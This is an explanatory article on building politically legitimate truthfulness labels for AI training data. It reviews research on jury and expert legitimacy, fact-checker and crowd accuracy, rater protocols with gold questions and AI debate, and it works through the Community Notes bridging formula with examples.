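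Participants in Pan's experiment had similar doubts about their peers. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought the vetting was too weak. These complaints fit with Martel and colleagues' finding that a knowledge test helps. Many participants also disliked leaving a decision to one person, and 46% named paid contractors as the least impartial of the four processes. This is relevant to AI developers because, of the four, paid contractors are the closest to the raters they usually hire. Pan and colleagues recommend telling users when several contractors review each post, which would be easy where several already do.

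The paid contractor's legitimacy score, however, was not statistically distinguishable from those of the algorithm, the jury or even the expert panel. The study had only 93 participants, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. It also produced no clear result about political affiliation, so Martel and colleagues' much larger sample is a better guide to the parties' views.

Participants' agreement with the decision had the biggest influence on legitimacy. Going from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement changed the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. A developer who chooses judges carefully can still lose much of one side's goodwill when a batch of labels goes against that side. It is safer to expect some unpopular verdicts from the start, and to ask people about the process both before and after they know the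 results.

### Trust in notes that both sides approved

Community Notes chooses notes by combining ratings instead of relying on a fixed panel. Its method, called bridging, gives more weight to approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Readers on both sides might find a note easier to accept if both sides helped choose it.

In an early evaluation of Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, Wojcik and colleagues (2022) concluded that it could inform people's understanding and reduce the spread of misinformation. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) found that Americans on both sides of politics saw the notes as more trustworthy than simple labels that marked a post as misleading without explaining why. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites their finding on trust, along with evidence that users find the notes informative and tend to agree with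 them.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bridging. Unlike a bare label, a note gives reasons, and readers may trust those reasons more than the crowd that approved them. An experiment on bridging itself would show people the same note and vary only what they learn about how it was selected. The result would matter to developers. If readers' trust comes mostly from the explanation, a chatbot that explains its correction and links to evidence might earn much of the same trust, whoever labeled the claims. The explanation won't be enough if that trust depends mostly on the crowd.

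The sources a note cites also seem to matter. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) covers 21,307 notes linking to websites that an outside group had rated for political bias. Notes that linked to a highly biased site, such as Breitbart, were about 7% less likely to be seen as helpful than notes that linked to one with little bias, such as Reuters. The effect is small, and notes with partisan links may have been worse in other ways. But the finding fits with the AP-NORC poll, in which 71% of adults said that an explanation of how information was gathered is very or extremely important to whether they consider it factual. Showing raters' sources along with their verdicts is an easy precaution.

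*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out that notes on contentious political issues rarely reach the agreement required for readers to see them, even when the facts are clear. The notes that readers judge in these studies may therefore be the easier cases, and readers' trust in them might not extend to a process that had to give a verdict on every claim.

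Readers' trust in a note also differs from the legitimacy that Martel and colleagues measured. A reader may find one note helpful because it is well written and suits her views, without agreeing that the system should decide the next dispute. Surveys of platform users also differ in which of the two they measure. People in Martel's experiment gave low scores to small juries of randomly chosen platform users, but those juries, unlike Community Notes, had no rule requiring agreement between opponents. The low scores therefore don't show how legitimate people would find Community Notes.

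### Trusting a judge and believing the verdict

People sometimes change their minds because of a source they say they distrust. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Martel and Rand found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines among people with little trust in fact-checkers, though less than among people with more trust. Earlier research that Martel and colleagues cite found that labels had more effect when people thought they came from fact-checkers than from the public, and the least effect when they were attributed to AI.

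AI fact-checkers can change beliefs too. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes experiments in which people interacted with chatbots that fact-checked news headlines and either matched or opposed their politics. When the chatbots labeled headlines correctly, both liberals and conservatives came to trust true headlines more and false ones less. But in one study, trust in false headlines fell less when the headline suited the participant's own side. In another, conservatives ended up trusting the true headlines that had needed a fact-check less than liberals did.

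These results are compatible with the AP-NORC poll, in which hardly anyone said that an AI's verification would make information seem factual. The poll asked about AI in general, whereas the people who changed their judgments had talked to a particular AI fact-checker that gave them specific information. They may have found the information convincing without forming any view about whether the chatbot deserved authority.

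A developer shouldn't use changed belief as evidence of legitimacy. A conservative user might accept a chatbot's correction about crime statistics but still think the company had no right to choose left-leaning raters, and he may support a politician who promises to investigate the company. Conversely, a liberal user might accept that a balanced panel was entitled to decide but still believe it decided wrongly.

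Changing people's beliefs is desirable only when the label is correct. So a study of a labeling process should measure at least three things separately: whether people believe the claim before and after seeing the label, whether the label is correct, and whether people regard the process as legitimate.

### A bipartisan panel behind an AI judge

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, uses a panel of experts from both parties, an arrangement that Martel and colleagues left out. Having experts read every answer a model gives would be too expensive, so Forum AI fits AI judges to the experts' consensus and uses them to evaluate the rest. The company reports that on NewsBench, its test of how models handle news, its AI judges agree with the experts 86% of the time.

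To fit an AI judge, developers generally start with a sample of answers that the experts have graded. They write down the standards behind those grades and give them to a language model as instructions for grading the same answers. They then revise the instructions, or train the model further, until its grades match the experts' closely enough. Ideally, they also check the match on answers not used in the fitting.

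An 86% match is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts gave each grade. If they had approved 80% of the answers, a judge that approved everything would agree with them 80% of the time. The average can also hide failures on political subjects. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers concern contested claims, and the AI judge matches the experts on 95% of the other 800. It would disagree with them on 40 of those 800. An overall match of 86% means 140 disagreements, so the other 100 would be on contested claims, and the judge would match the experts on only half of those claims. This hypothetical example shows why a developer should ask for the agreement rate on contested claims separately.

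The shared verdict of Republican and Democratic experts is a sensible target when they agree, but when they split, someone has to decide whether to drop the claim, call it unsettled or take a majority vote. Those are the claims on which partisans most want to know who decided. Selecting the experts raises the same question. Party membership alone doesn't guarantee that the public will feel represented, because a former official may be a Republican whose colleagues respect her but whom many Republican voters consider a traitor.

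Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it gains if AI developers regard its experts' verdicts as authoritative and pay for evaluations based on them. Its figures may still be right, but a buyer should want someone else to check them.

The 86% figure measures whether software reproduces the panel's judgments. There appears to be no public test of whether ordinary Republicans and Democrats accept those judgments. Existing experiments suggest conflicting answers, because people tend to give experts high legitimacy scores and algorithms low ones, and an AI judge fitted to experts is a bit of both. Martel and colleagues suggest that using expert or well-qualified lay panels to set the standards for algorithms might give the software some of the panels' legitimacy, but they didn't test this.

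A fairly simple experiment could test whether a bipartisan expert panel's legitimacy carries over to an AI judge fitted to it. Researchers could show people from both parties a verdict they disagree with and tell some that it came from professional fact-checkers, some that it came from the panel, and some that it came from the AI judge. Similar legitimacy scores for the panel and the AI judge would mean that it does. If the AI judge scored much lower, the developer would have to keep people visibly involved, at least in appeals and the most disputed cases.

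## How accurate raters are and how to get careful judgments

A panel that both sides accept can still be wrong, so developers also have to measure how accurate its raters are. This is difficult for contested claims because there is no answer key that both sides trust. Most researchers instead compare raters' judgments with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The more often fact-checkers disagree with one another, the less informative this comparison is.

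### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checkers' published verdicts rarely contradict each other. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims that both had checked and found only one real conflict. It arose because PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American" and rated the claim mostly false, according to the press release *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023). However, 228 of the 749 pairs of ratings conflicted before the researchers examined them by hand and adjusted for differences in how the two sites rate claims, according to the study's appendix (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*).

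Fact-checkers agree less about how false a claim is than about whether it is false. The overview article *Fact checking* describes a study by Chloe Lim, who found 77 statements that both PolitiFact and The Washington Post had checked. The two organizations gave the same rating to 49 (64%) and close ratings to another 22. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared the same organizations on false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. They found no disagreement about basic truthfulness but only moderate agreement about how deceptive the statements were.

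These comparisons cover only claims that two organizations chose to check, and such claims are probably clearer than most. Agreement was much lower when someone else chose the material. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three professional fact-checkers to research 207 news articles, mostly ones that Facebook's software had flagged as possibly false or widely shared. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of the articles. Their more detailed accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, or 0.56 for political articles, where 1 means that two people's ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The fact-checkers discussed some of their differences in a trial round, and the researchers found reasoned disagreements rather than careless work.

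A published verdict can hide disagreement among fact-checkers. PolitiFact's editors each submit a rating and the majority decides, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). A claim that split the editors two to one can therefore look as certain as one they all agreed on.

This disagreement among fact-checkers limits how closely any rater can match them. Suppose each fact-checker's rating is the truth plus random error, and the errors are unrelated. If the ratings of two equally accurate fact-checkers correlate at r, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with either's at √r. That is about 0.79 for r = 0.62 and about 0.75 for the political correlation of 0.56, so even a perfect judge would appear to make mistakes. If the fact-checkers also share some errors, comparing a rater with them can't detect those errors.

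### How well ordinary people do

Allen and colleagues tested whether a politically balanced crowd could do the same job as their fact-checkers. In February 2020 they recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated 20 of the articles. Half saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw who had published the article. The researchers then drew balanced crowds of different sizes from these participants and compared each crowd's average rating with the fact-checkers' average.

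With eight raters per article who could see the publisher, the crowd's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' ratings, which is not statistically different from the 0.62 between pairs of fact-checkers. With 22 raters, the correlation reached 0.66. The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well on political articles as on others. Each rating took 36 seconds on average, so a crowd of ten cost about 90 cents per article.

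That is impressive for people who did no research, but the comparison favors the crowd because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than a single rating and is therefore easier to match. Under the simple assumptions above, the ratings of a fourth, equally good fact-checker would correlate with that average at about 0.72.

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) compared crowds and journalists more fairly by testing how well both predicted the ratings of the same journalist, whose ratings they had set aside. About eight lay raters who opened the article but did no research predicted those ratings as well as another journalist did. Even 54 such raters predicted them less well than two journalists did.

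Crowds are less accurate on articles that professional fact-checkers disagree about. Allen and colleagues estimated how often a crowd of 26 would rate a randomly chosen true article above one that was not true. The figure was at least 90% when the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% when they disagreed.

Raters also struggle with news that is only a day or two old. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) concluded that ordinary users can't effectively identify false news in real time. The researchers collected ratings of 135 popular articles from low-quality sites within 72 hours of publication (*A Modest Ox*, Tech Policy Press, 2021). Balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single fact-checker matched the others 72.8% of the time. Limiting the crowd to people with high political knowledge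 raised its agreement only to 64%. More complex statistical methods reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that professional fact-checkers scored on the articles used for that test.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why their results diverge. Many of the articles Allen and colleagues used were months or years old, so the facts were better established, and some came from mainstream outlets. Their raters also saw only the headline and opening sentence, whereas Godel and colleagues sent people the full article. The age of the claim is probably the easiest of these for a developer to control. Waiting a few weeks before labeling a breaking story would give raters more evidence to find, but a chatbot's users will ask about the story immediately.

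Later research generally supports the more optimistic view. The review *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* concludes that groups of laypeople can identify misinformation even though individuals often can't. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at tweets judged both by Community Notes contributors and by users who replied with links to professional fact-checks. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed 80.2% of the time, and more often on misleading tweets than on accurate ones.

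### Making raters look for evidence

The clearest way to improve lay ratings is to require some research. Resnick and colleagues randomly assigned raters to one of three versions of a rating task, using 368 articles from the two studies above. Some raters just opened the article and rated how misleading it was. Others had to search for evidence before rating and paste a link to the best source they found. The rest received up to four links the searchers had found, including the most popular link among liberals and the most popular among conservatives. In each version, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each article.

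| Result | No research | Own search | Links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, political articles from Facebook's set | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

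Research brought the two sides closer together, most of all on political articles from Facebook's set, but it barely changed partisan agreement on the newer articles from Godel's set.

Sharing links made individual raters more consistent, but larger panels did better when everyone searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who look at the same links tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their ratings doesn't cancel those mistakes out. They suspect that combining the two methods would work best.

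Some of the improvement may have come from the searchers being more conscientious to begin with. About 41% of those assigned to the version without research passed the qualification stage, compared with 28% of those who had to search, because the harder task led more people to drop out or fail the quiz on the instructions. A developer would benefit from conscientious raters anyway, but should check that the harder task does not drive away more people from one political side. The researchers also paid more for either kind of research, $1 per article instead of 50 cents.

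### Sorting raters by their politics

A balanced panel requires a rule for deciding which side each rater is on. Resnick and colleagues asked raters about party and ideology, and counted them as liberal only if they leaned both liberal and Democratic, conservative only if they leaned both conservative and Republican, and moderate otherwise. Outsiders can easily understand and check such a rule, but it may also reveal a shortage of raters on one side. Across the three versions of the task, 608 liberals but only 350 conservatives submitted ratings, so each conservative had to rate more articles on average.

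Party can be a poor guide to disagreement on a particular subject, since many Republicans support vaccination and many Democrats oppose a given gun law. A developer can instead ask raters for their position on the issue. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did this for COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screening 650 people to find 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 skeptics. Both groups started with almost the same accuracy on specific claims, at 64% and 62%, so people with different general beliefs can be about equally good at judging details.

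Community Notes uses a person's past ratings, which can reveal divisions that no questionnaire covered. But new raters have no past ratings, so a developer would first need everyone to label the same set of claims.

No experiment appears to have compared how well these three measures work for truthfulness labels. A sensible approach is to recruit by party and ideology, because the public will ask about those, and also record each rater's position on the issue. If a panel has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats but nearly everyone on it supports the policy in question, the developer should recruit again.

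### Hiding the source

In Allen and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw the publisher agreed slightly more with the fact-checkers. The correlation was 0.03 to 0.06 higher, and the difference was statistically significant only for crowds of 24 or more. Hiding the publisher might stop raters from rewarding outlets they like, but it probably makes their ratings slightly less accurate.

The experiment tested publishers, not politicians, and a politician's name may be less informative than an outlet's record. The Dutch and American experiment described earlier found that hiding a party's name barely changed how people read its statements. The findings so far suggest that hiding names is a modest precaution at best, and raters should still see where the evidence comes from.

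### Paying for correct answers

A Republican who says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may believe it, or may just be expressing support for his party. Paying for correct answers can help distinguish the two. If people give up a partisan answer for a small reward, they probably didn't hold it very firmly. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers to survey questions cut the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers by more than half. The gap shrank further when they also paid people a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know.

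This suggests that some disagreement among raters is insincere and fairly cheap to remove. But their questions had known answers, which contested claims generally lack. A developer who pays raters to match fact-checkers will teach them to guess what fact-checkers think. Allen and colleagues decided against such payments because they would expose the crowd to the same complaints of liberal bias that fact-checkers face.

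The solution is to pay raters for accuracy only on gold questions, which the developer mixes in with the others and which are claims already well established as true or false. As long as raters can't tell which claims are gold, they have a reason to be careful with all of them. They might work out that a claim about last year's official inflation rate is gold and one about the causes of inflation isn't, so gold questions should resemble the rest as closely as possible.

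### Letting raters discuss

Discussion slightly increases the legitimacy of most panels but can make their labels less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared panels that deliberated with panels whose members voted independently. The claims were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Weighted voting, which counts some judges' votes more than others', worked best for people, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%.

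They also found that when a panel of similar judges deliberated, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

A developer should therefore collect each rater's independent rating before any discussion and keep it on record. If the panel then talks, it should include people from both sides, and the developer should use gold questions to check whether the ratings after discussion are more accurate than the first ones. These experiments didn't use political claims, so partisans might behave differently.

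### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

AI models can also help raters by arguing both sides of a claim. Rahman and colleagues gave 68 participants COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Participants first said whether a claim was true or false, then watched two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources. They could question either copy before answering again. In other sessions they talked to a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

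| Judges | Two-sided debate, before and after | Single adviser, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% correct | 63.4% to 55.9% correct |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% to 69.0% correct | 59.3% to 64.3% correct |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and skeptical judges by about 7 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues report a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for skeptics, which was not statistically significant, but those figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after talking to the single adviser. The gap arose mostly because the single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate, so it doesn't show that skeptics learned less from the debates.

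When a developer shows raters an AI's analysis, a persuasive AI can mislead careful people. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and a single AI adviser argued against it, only 39.5% of their final answers were still right. Adding an AI that argues for the other side provides some protection.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the argument itself. No participants simply read the sources that the two AIs cited, which would have been cheaper than a session lasting about 11 minutes. The experiment also involved few people and only one subject. (The researchers tried climate claims too, but only with AI judges.)

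Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with their science and technology claims. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. They deliberately had about half the judges start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which helps explain the low starting point. Still, 58% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Debate seems most useful as an extra step after searching, for claims that still divide raters.

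### AI models as labelers

Standard AI models are poor at labeling political claims from memory, although using them could save a developer a lot of money. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each of PolitiFact's six levels. Reasoning added little, and web search helped moderately.

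Scores rose as high as 0.90 when the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the system usually retrieved the summary for the claim being judged, so a model could score well by copying the verdict. The result shows that models can reliably apply a fact-checker's work, which is useful for matching new posts to old verdicts, but it provides little evidence about whether they can judge a claim that nobody has checked.

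The low scores may also be misleading. Soprano and colleagues found that PolitiFact's six levels are hard to reproduce exactly, even for pooled human raters. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far more capable. On Carro and colleagues' science claims, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 85% of the time without help and 90% after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, dropped from 85% to 79% after reading debates, though this could be due to chance.

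Rahman and colleagues tried to make AI judges stand in for people with particular views by giving GPT-4o their participants' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates tailored to these personas, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. But the AI judges gave the same answer as the person they were imitating only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. They may be good judges of COVID-19 claims, but a developer couldn't honestly describe their labels as the views of skeptics.

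### Why agreement can't settle neutrality

If an AI labeler agrees with fact-checkers on 95% of political claims, its developer might present this as evidence that it is neutral. A conservative who thinks fact-checkers lean left would see it as evidence of bias, and the figure is compatible with both views.

If fact-checkers mislabel ten of 100 contested claims, and all ten mistakes go against the right, a model that copies their labels will agree with them on all 100. A model that labels every claim correctly will agree with them on only 90, so anyone who selects models by their agreement with fact-checkers will choose the biased one.

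In a study by Resnick and colleagues, liberal raters agreed with journalists more than conservative raters did. Among raters who searched for evidence, about two liberals were enough to match one journalist, but it took five or six conservatives. The liberals may have been better at the task, or the journalists may have shared their bias. The researchers point out that their data can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody observed the truth directly. Allen and colleagues found the same partisan difference, which has the same two possible explanations.

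DeVerna and colleagues found that models with web search cited sources with a strong liberal lean. They measured the lean by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared each site on Twitter, which shows who likes a source but not whether it is accurate. A conservative may reasonably object to the imbalance, but it doesn't prove that the resulting labels are wrong.

Gold questions can reveal some labeler bias without relying on fact-checkers for the answers. If a labeler wrongly rejects true claims that help Republicans more often than true claims that help Democrats, the developer has direct evidence of bias. However, only fairly clear claims have secure answers, so a labeler could treat both sides equally on gold questions and still favor one where the evidence is less clear.

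### A sample rating task

The task below combines these findings and uses an invented claim. Nobody has tested this exact combination, so a developer should try it on a small scale first.

Raters judge the claim "The city's 2024 minimum wage increase reduced the number of restaurant jobs there within a year." They see the city's name, the date of the increase and a definition of "restaurant jobs" that people from both sides approved, but not who made the claim.

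**Instructions.**

> Judge only whether this statement is true, not whether the wage increase was a good idea. Before you answer, search for evidence for at least five minutes. Paste one link to the best evidence for the statement and one to the best evidence against it. Then choose true, partly true, false or unsettled, and say how confident you are from 0 to 100. Choose "unsettled" if good evidence points both ways or is missing. If the wording is unclear, report that instead of choosing a label. Some statements have known answers, and you will earn a bonus for each of those you get right.

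Raters do their own search and submit a label before they are shown any evidence. They then see the links most popular among liberals, among conservatives and among the remaining raters, and may change their label. The developer keeps both labels. If liberals and conservatives still disagree, raters can read a debate between two AI models, but never an argument from one model alone.

**Gold questions.** Each session contains 20 claims, including four gold questions whose answers come from records that reviewers from both parties accepted in advance, such as certified vote counts. Half of the gold answers are awkward for Democrats and half for Republicans. Without that balance, a rule that removes inaccurate raters could remove people mostly from one side. After five sessions a rater has answered 20 gold questions, and the developer might keep those who got at least 15 right. Someone guessing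 between true and false would reach 15 only about 2% of the time. The developer should also compare each side's accuracy on welcome and unwelcome answers, because a rater who gets nine out of ten right when the answer suits her party and six out of ten when it doesn't would still reach 15.

Thirty people rate each claim: 12 liberals, 12 conservatives and six who fit neither group. In Resnick's experiment, about 15 raters who searched for evidence did as well as three journalists, so 30 leaves room for absences and for reporting each side's results separately. Respondents in Martel's survey also considered lay juries as legitimate as experts when the juries had 30 members. For 1,000 claims, the developer needs 30,000 ratings, plus 7,500 for the gold questions. At the $1 per rating that Resnick and colleagues paid in 2020, the ratings would cost $37,500 before bonuses. Longer searches at today's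 wages would cost considerably more.

The developer should store each side's ratings separately. If all 12 liberals call a claim true and all 12 conservatives call it false, the total is 12 against 12. It is the same if each side splits six to six, but then the disagreement isn't between liberals and conservatives.

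## Combining ratings so that agreement across the divide counts

Once 30 people have judged a claim, the developer needs a rule for turning their judgments into one label. The rule can affect the outcome as much as the choice of raters does. Community Notes has used two such rules, which allows some comparison. Its raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether a claim is true, so a developer has to adapt these rules before using them for truthfulness labels.

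### Counting everyone or counting each side

Suppose 60 raters on the left and 40 on the right judge two notes. Note A gets approval from 57 of the left raters and 8 of the right. Note B gets 39 and 26. Each note has 65 approvals out of 100, so a simple majority rule displays both, even though most raters on the right reject note A.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't reliably solve this. Twitter (now X) began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful" (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*). Neither note in the example would pass. But if the pool had 90 left raters and 10 right raters, and each side approved at the same rates as before, note A would have 87.5% approval and note B would still have 65%, so the system would display only note A, the partisan one. Outside researchers also warned that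 organized groups could exploit the 84% rule.

Under the lower-side rule, the developer instead calculates each side's approval rate separately and keeps the lower one. Note A gets 20%, because only 8 of the 40 raters on the right approved it, and note B gets 65%. If the developer requires 60%, note B passes, and note A fails however many raters on the left join the pool. Either side can therefore veto a note by withholding approval.

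To use this rule, the developer has to know which side each rater is on. Wojcik and colleagues describe two earlier systems that also relied on groups. One was a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans liked. The other, Polis, is an online tool for public consultation that sorts participants into clusters by their opinions and promotes statements that have support across clusters. Birdwatch had no information about its raters' beliefs, so its designers estimated each rater's viewpoint from the ratings and placed everyone on a continuous line instead of in groups.

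### The Community Notes formula

The model predicts how each rater will judge each note:

r(u,n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u)·f(n)

Here r(u,n) is the predicted rating of note n by rater u. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The other terms are:

- μ, the global intercept, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i(u), the rater intercept, which is higher for lenient raters and lower for strict ones.
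- i(n), the note intercept, which is the note's helpfulness score.
- f(u) and f(n), the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides.

For example, take μ = 0.20, a slightly lenient rater with an intercept of 0.05, and a note with an intercept of 0.15. If the rater's factor is −0.5 and the note's is −0.2, their product adds 0.10 and the predicted rating is 0.50. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of +0.5, the product subtracts 0.10 and the predicted rating is 0.30.

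Shopping and video sites use similar formulas to recommend things that each customer will probably like. Community Notes instead uses its formula to set aside the part of a note's approval that comes from matching viewpoints or lenient raters, and judges the note by what is left, i(n).

### How the model is fitted

The viewpoints of raters and notes are all unknown at the start, so the computer has to estimate them together. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) did this with 212.9 million public ratings. They initially set the rater and note intercepts to zero, μ to 0.5 and the factors to small random values. The computer then predicted every rating, compared the predictions with the real ratings, and adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. It repeated this 300 times, which took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

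If a rater calls a note helpful when the model predicted 0.5, the next adjustment tends to raise both the note's and the rater's intercepts and move their factors toward the same side. Over many ratings, people who judge notes alike end up with similar factors.

The computer minimizes more than the prediction errors. It minimizes the following total:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

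The last two parts penalize large numbers, which keeps the model's estimates from becoming extreme for people and notes with few ratings. Sparse ratings were a serious problem for Birdwatch, where half the notes had four or fewer, so Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.

Much of the bridging effect comes from penalizing intercepts five times as heavily as factors. Suppose ten raters with a factor of −1 all call a note helpful, and nobody on the other side rates it. With μ at 0.20 and no rater leniency, about 0.80 of the approval is left to explain. The model can account for it by raising the note's intercept, which would mark the note as broadly helpful, or by moving its factor toward −1, which would mark it as appealing to one side. Because intercepts are penalized more, the solution with the lowest total penalty puts only about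 a sixth of the 0.80 into the intercept, for a score of about 0.13. With equal penalties, the split would be even and the score would be about 0.40.

If ten raters at +1 also call the note helpful, a factor can't account for approval from both sides, because it raises the prediction for one side and lowers it for the other. The intercept therefore has to rise, to about 0.79. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

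In the original system, a note with a score of at least 0.40 became "currently rated helpful," and Twitter could display it. A note scoring −0.08 or below became "currently rated not helpful." Notes in between needed more ratings.

### What the formula does with the two notes

To apply the formula to notes A and B, fix the left raters' factor at −1 and the right raters' at +1, keep μ at 0.20, and ignore penalties and rater leniency. The model then has two unknown numbers for each note, its intercept and its factor, and two approval rates to match. For note A, 95% of the left and 20% of the right approved:

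- Left: 0.20 + i(n) − f(n) = 0.95
- Right: 0.20 + i(n) + f(n) = 0.20

Averaging the two lines gives 0.20 + i(n) = 0.575, so note A scores 0.375. Its factor is −0.375, which places it on the left. Both approval rates for note B are 65%, so its factor is zero and its score is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.40, the system withholds note A and displays note B.

In this simplified case, a note's score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.20, so each side counts for half regardless of its size. A note needs an average of 60% to reach the 0.40 threshold, and note A falls just short. If two more raters on the right had approved it, that side's approval rate would have been 25%, the average would have been 60%, and the score would have been exactly 0.40.

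An average also allows strong support on one side to make up for weak support on the other. Suppose everyone on the left and 30% of the right approve a third note, C. Its average is 65%, the same as note B's.

| Note | Left approval | Right approval | All raters | Lower side | Formula score | Formula's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 65% | 20% | 0.375 | Withheld |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.45 | Displayed |
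| C | 100% | 30% | 72% | 30% | 0.45 | Displayed |

So the core formula gives neither side a veto in the usual sense. In the example, 70% of the right rejects note C and the system still displays it. The right can be sure of blocking a note only if fewer than 20% of its raters approve. X tells users that a note appears if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. That is accurate, but readers could easily think it means that most people on each side approved.

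The example also depends on placing the two sides at equal distances from zero. Suppose the left raters were at −0.8 and the right raters at +1.2, so that the average position of all 100 raters was zero. Note A would still have a factor of −0.375, but its score would be 0.45 (65% minus 0.20), the same as if everyone were counted equally, and the system would display it. In a real fit, the penalties help determine where zero falls. The penalty on rater factors favors a zero close to the average rater, so if one side has more raters, zero can shift toward that side. The penalty on note intercepts may counteract this shift. Developers should test the model on simulated raters in the same proportions as the real panel before assuming that it treats the two sides equally.

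### Extra checks in the current system

The formula is still at the center of Community Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) applied the official code to all the notes and ratings available on May 5, 2026, and used the note intercept as its measure of helpfulness. But X has added other checks, so a score of 0.40 doesn't guarantee that a note will be shown.

Some of these checks filter out raters. The 2022 version fitted the model once, gave notes provisional labels, and then removed raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time. It also removed people who had written too many unhelpful notes. These filters cut roughly half of the raters and ratings before the final fit. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model gives all the remaining raters equal influence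 once it has accounted for ideology, and they propose estimating each rater's quality as well.

A developer shouldn't copy the 66% filter for truthfulness labels. It would remove raters for disagreeing with the provisional result, even when they were right. Gold questions are a better way to find careless or inaccurate raters, because their correct answers don't depend on what the rest of the panel thinks.

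Andreou and Sirivianos report that the system also requires a note's factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, requires a minimum surplus of helpful ratings, and filters notes by the reasons raters give. The limit on the factor wouldn't stop note C, whose factor is −0.35. With raters at −1 and +1, a factor of 0.5 in either direction would mean that everyone on one side approved the note and no one on the other side did.

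X does compare the sides directly when it rejects notes. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the official guide, added a rule for notes that both sides dislike. It applies when raters with positive factors and raters with negative factors each give the note an average rating of 0.4 or less, the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less, and each side has at least three raters. A note with averages of 0.20 and 0.35 would meet both rating thresholds. The rule would not apply to Note A, because the left likes it.

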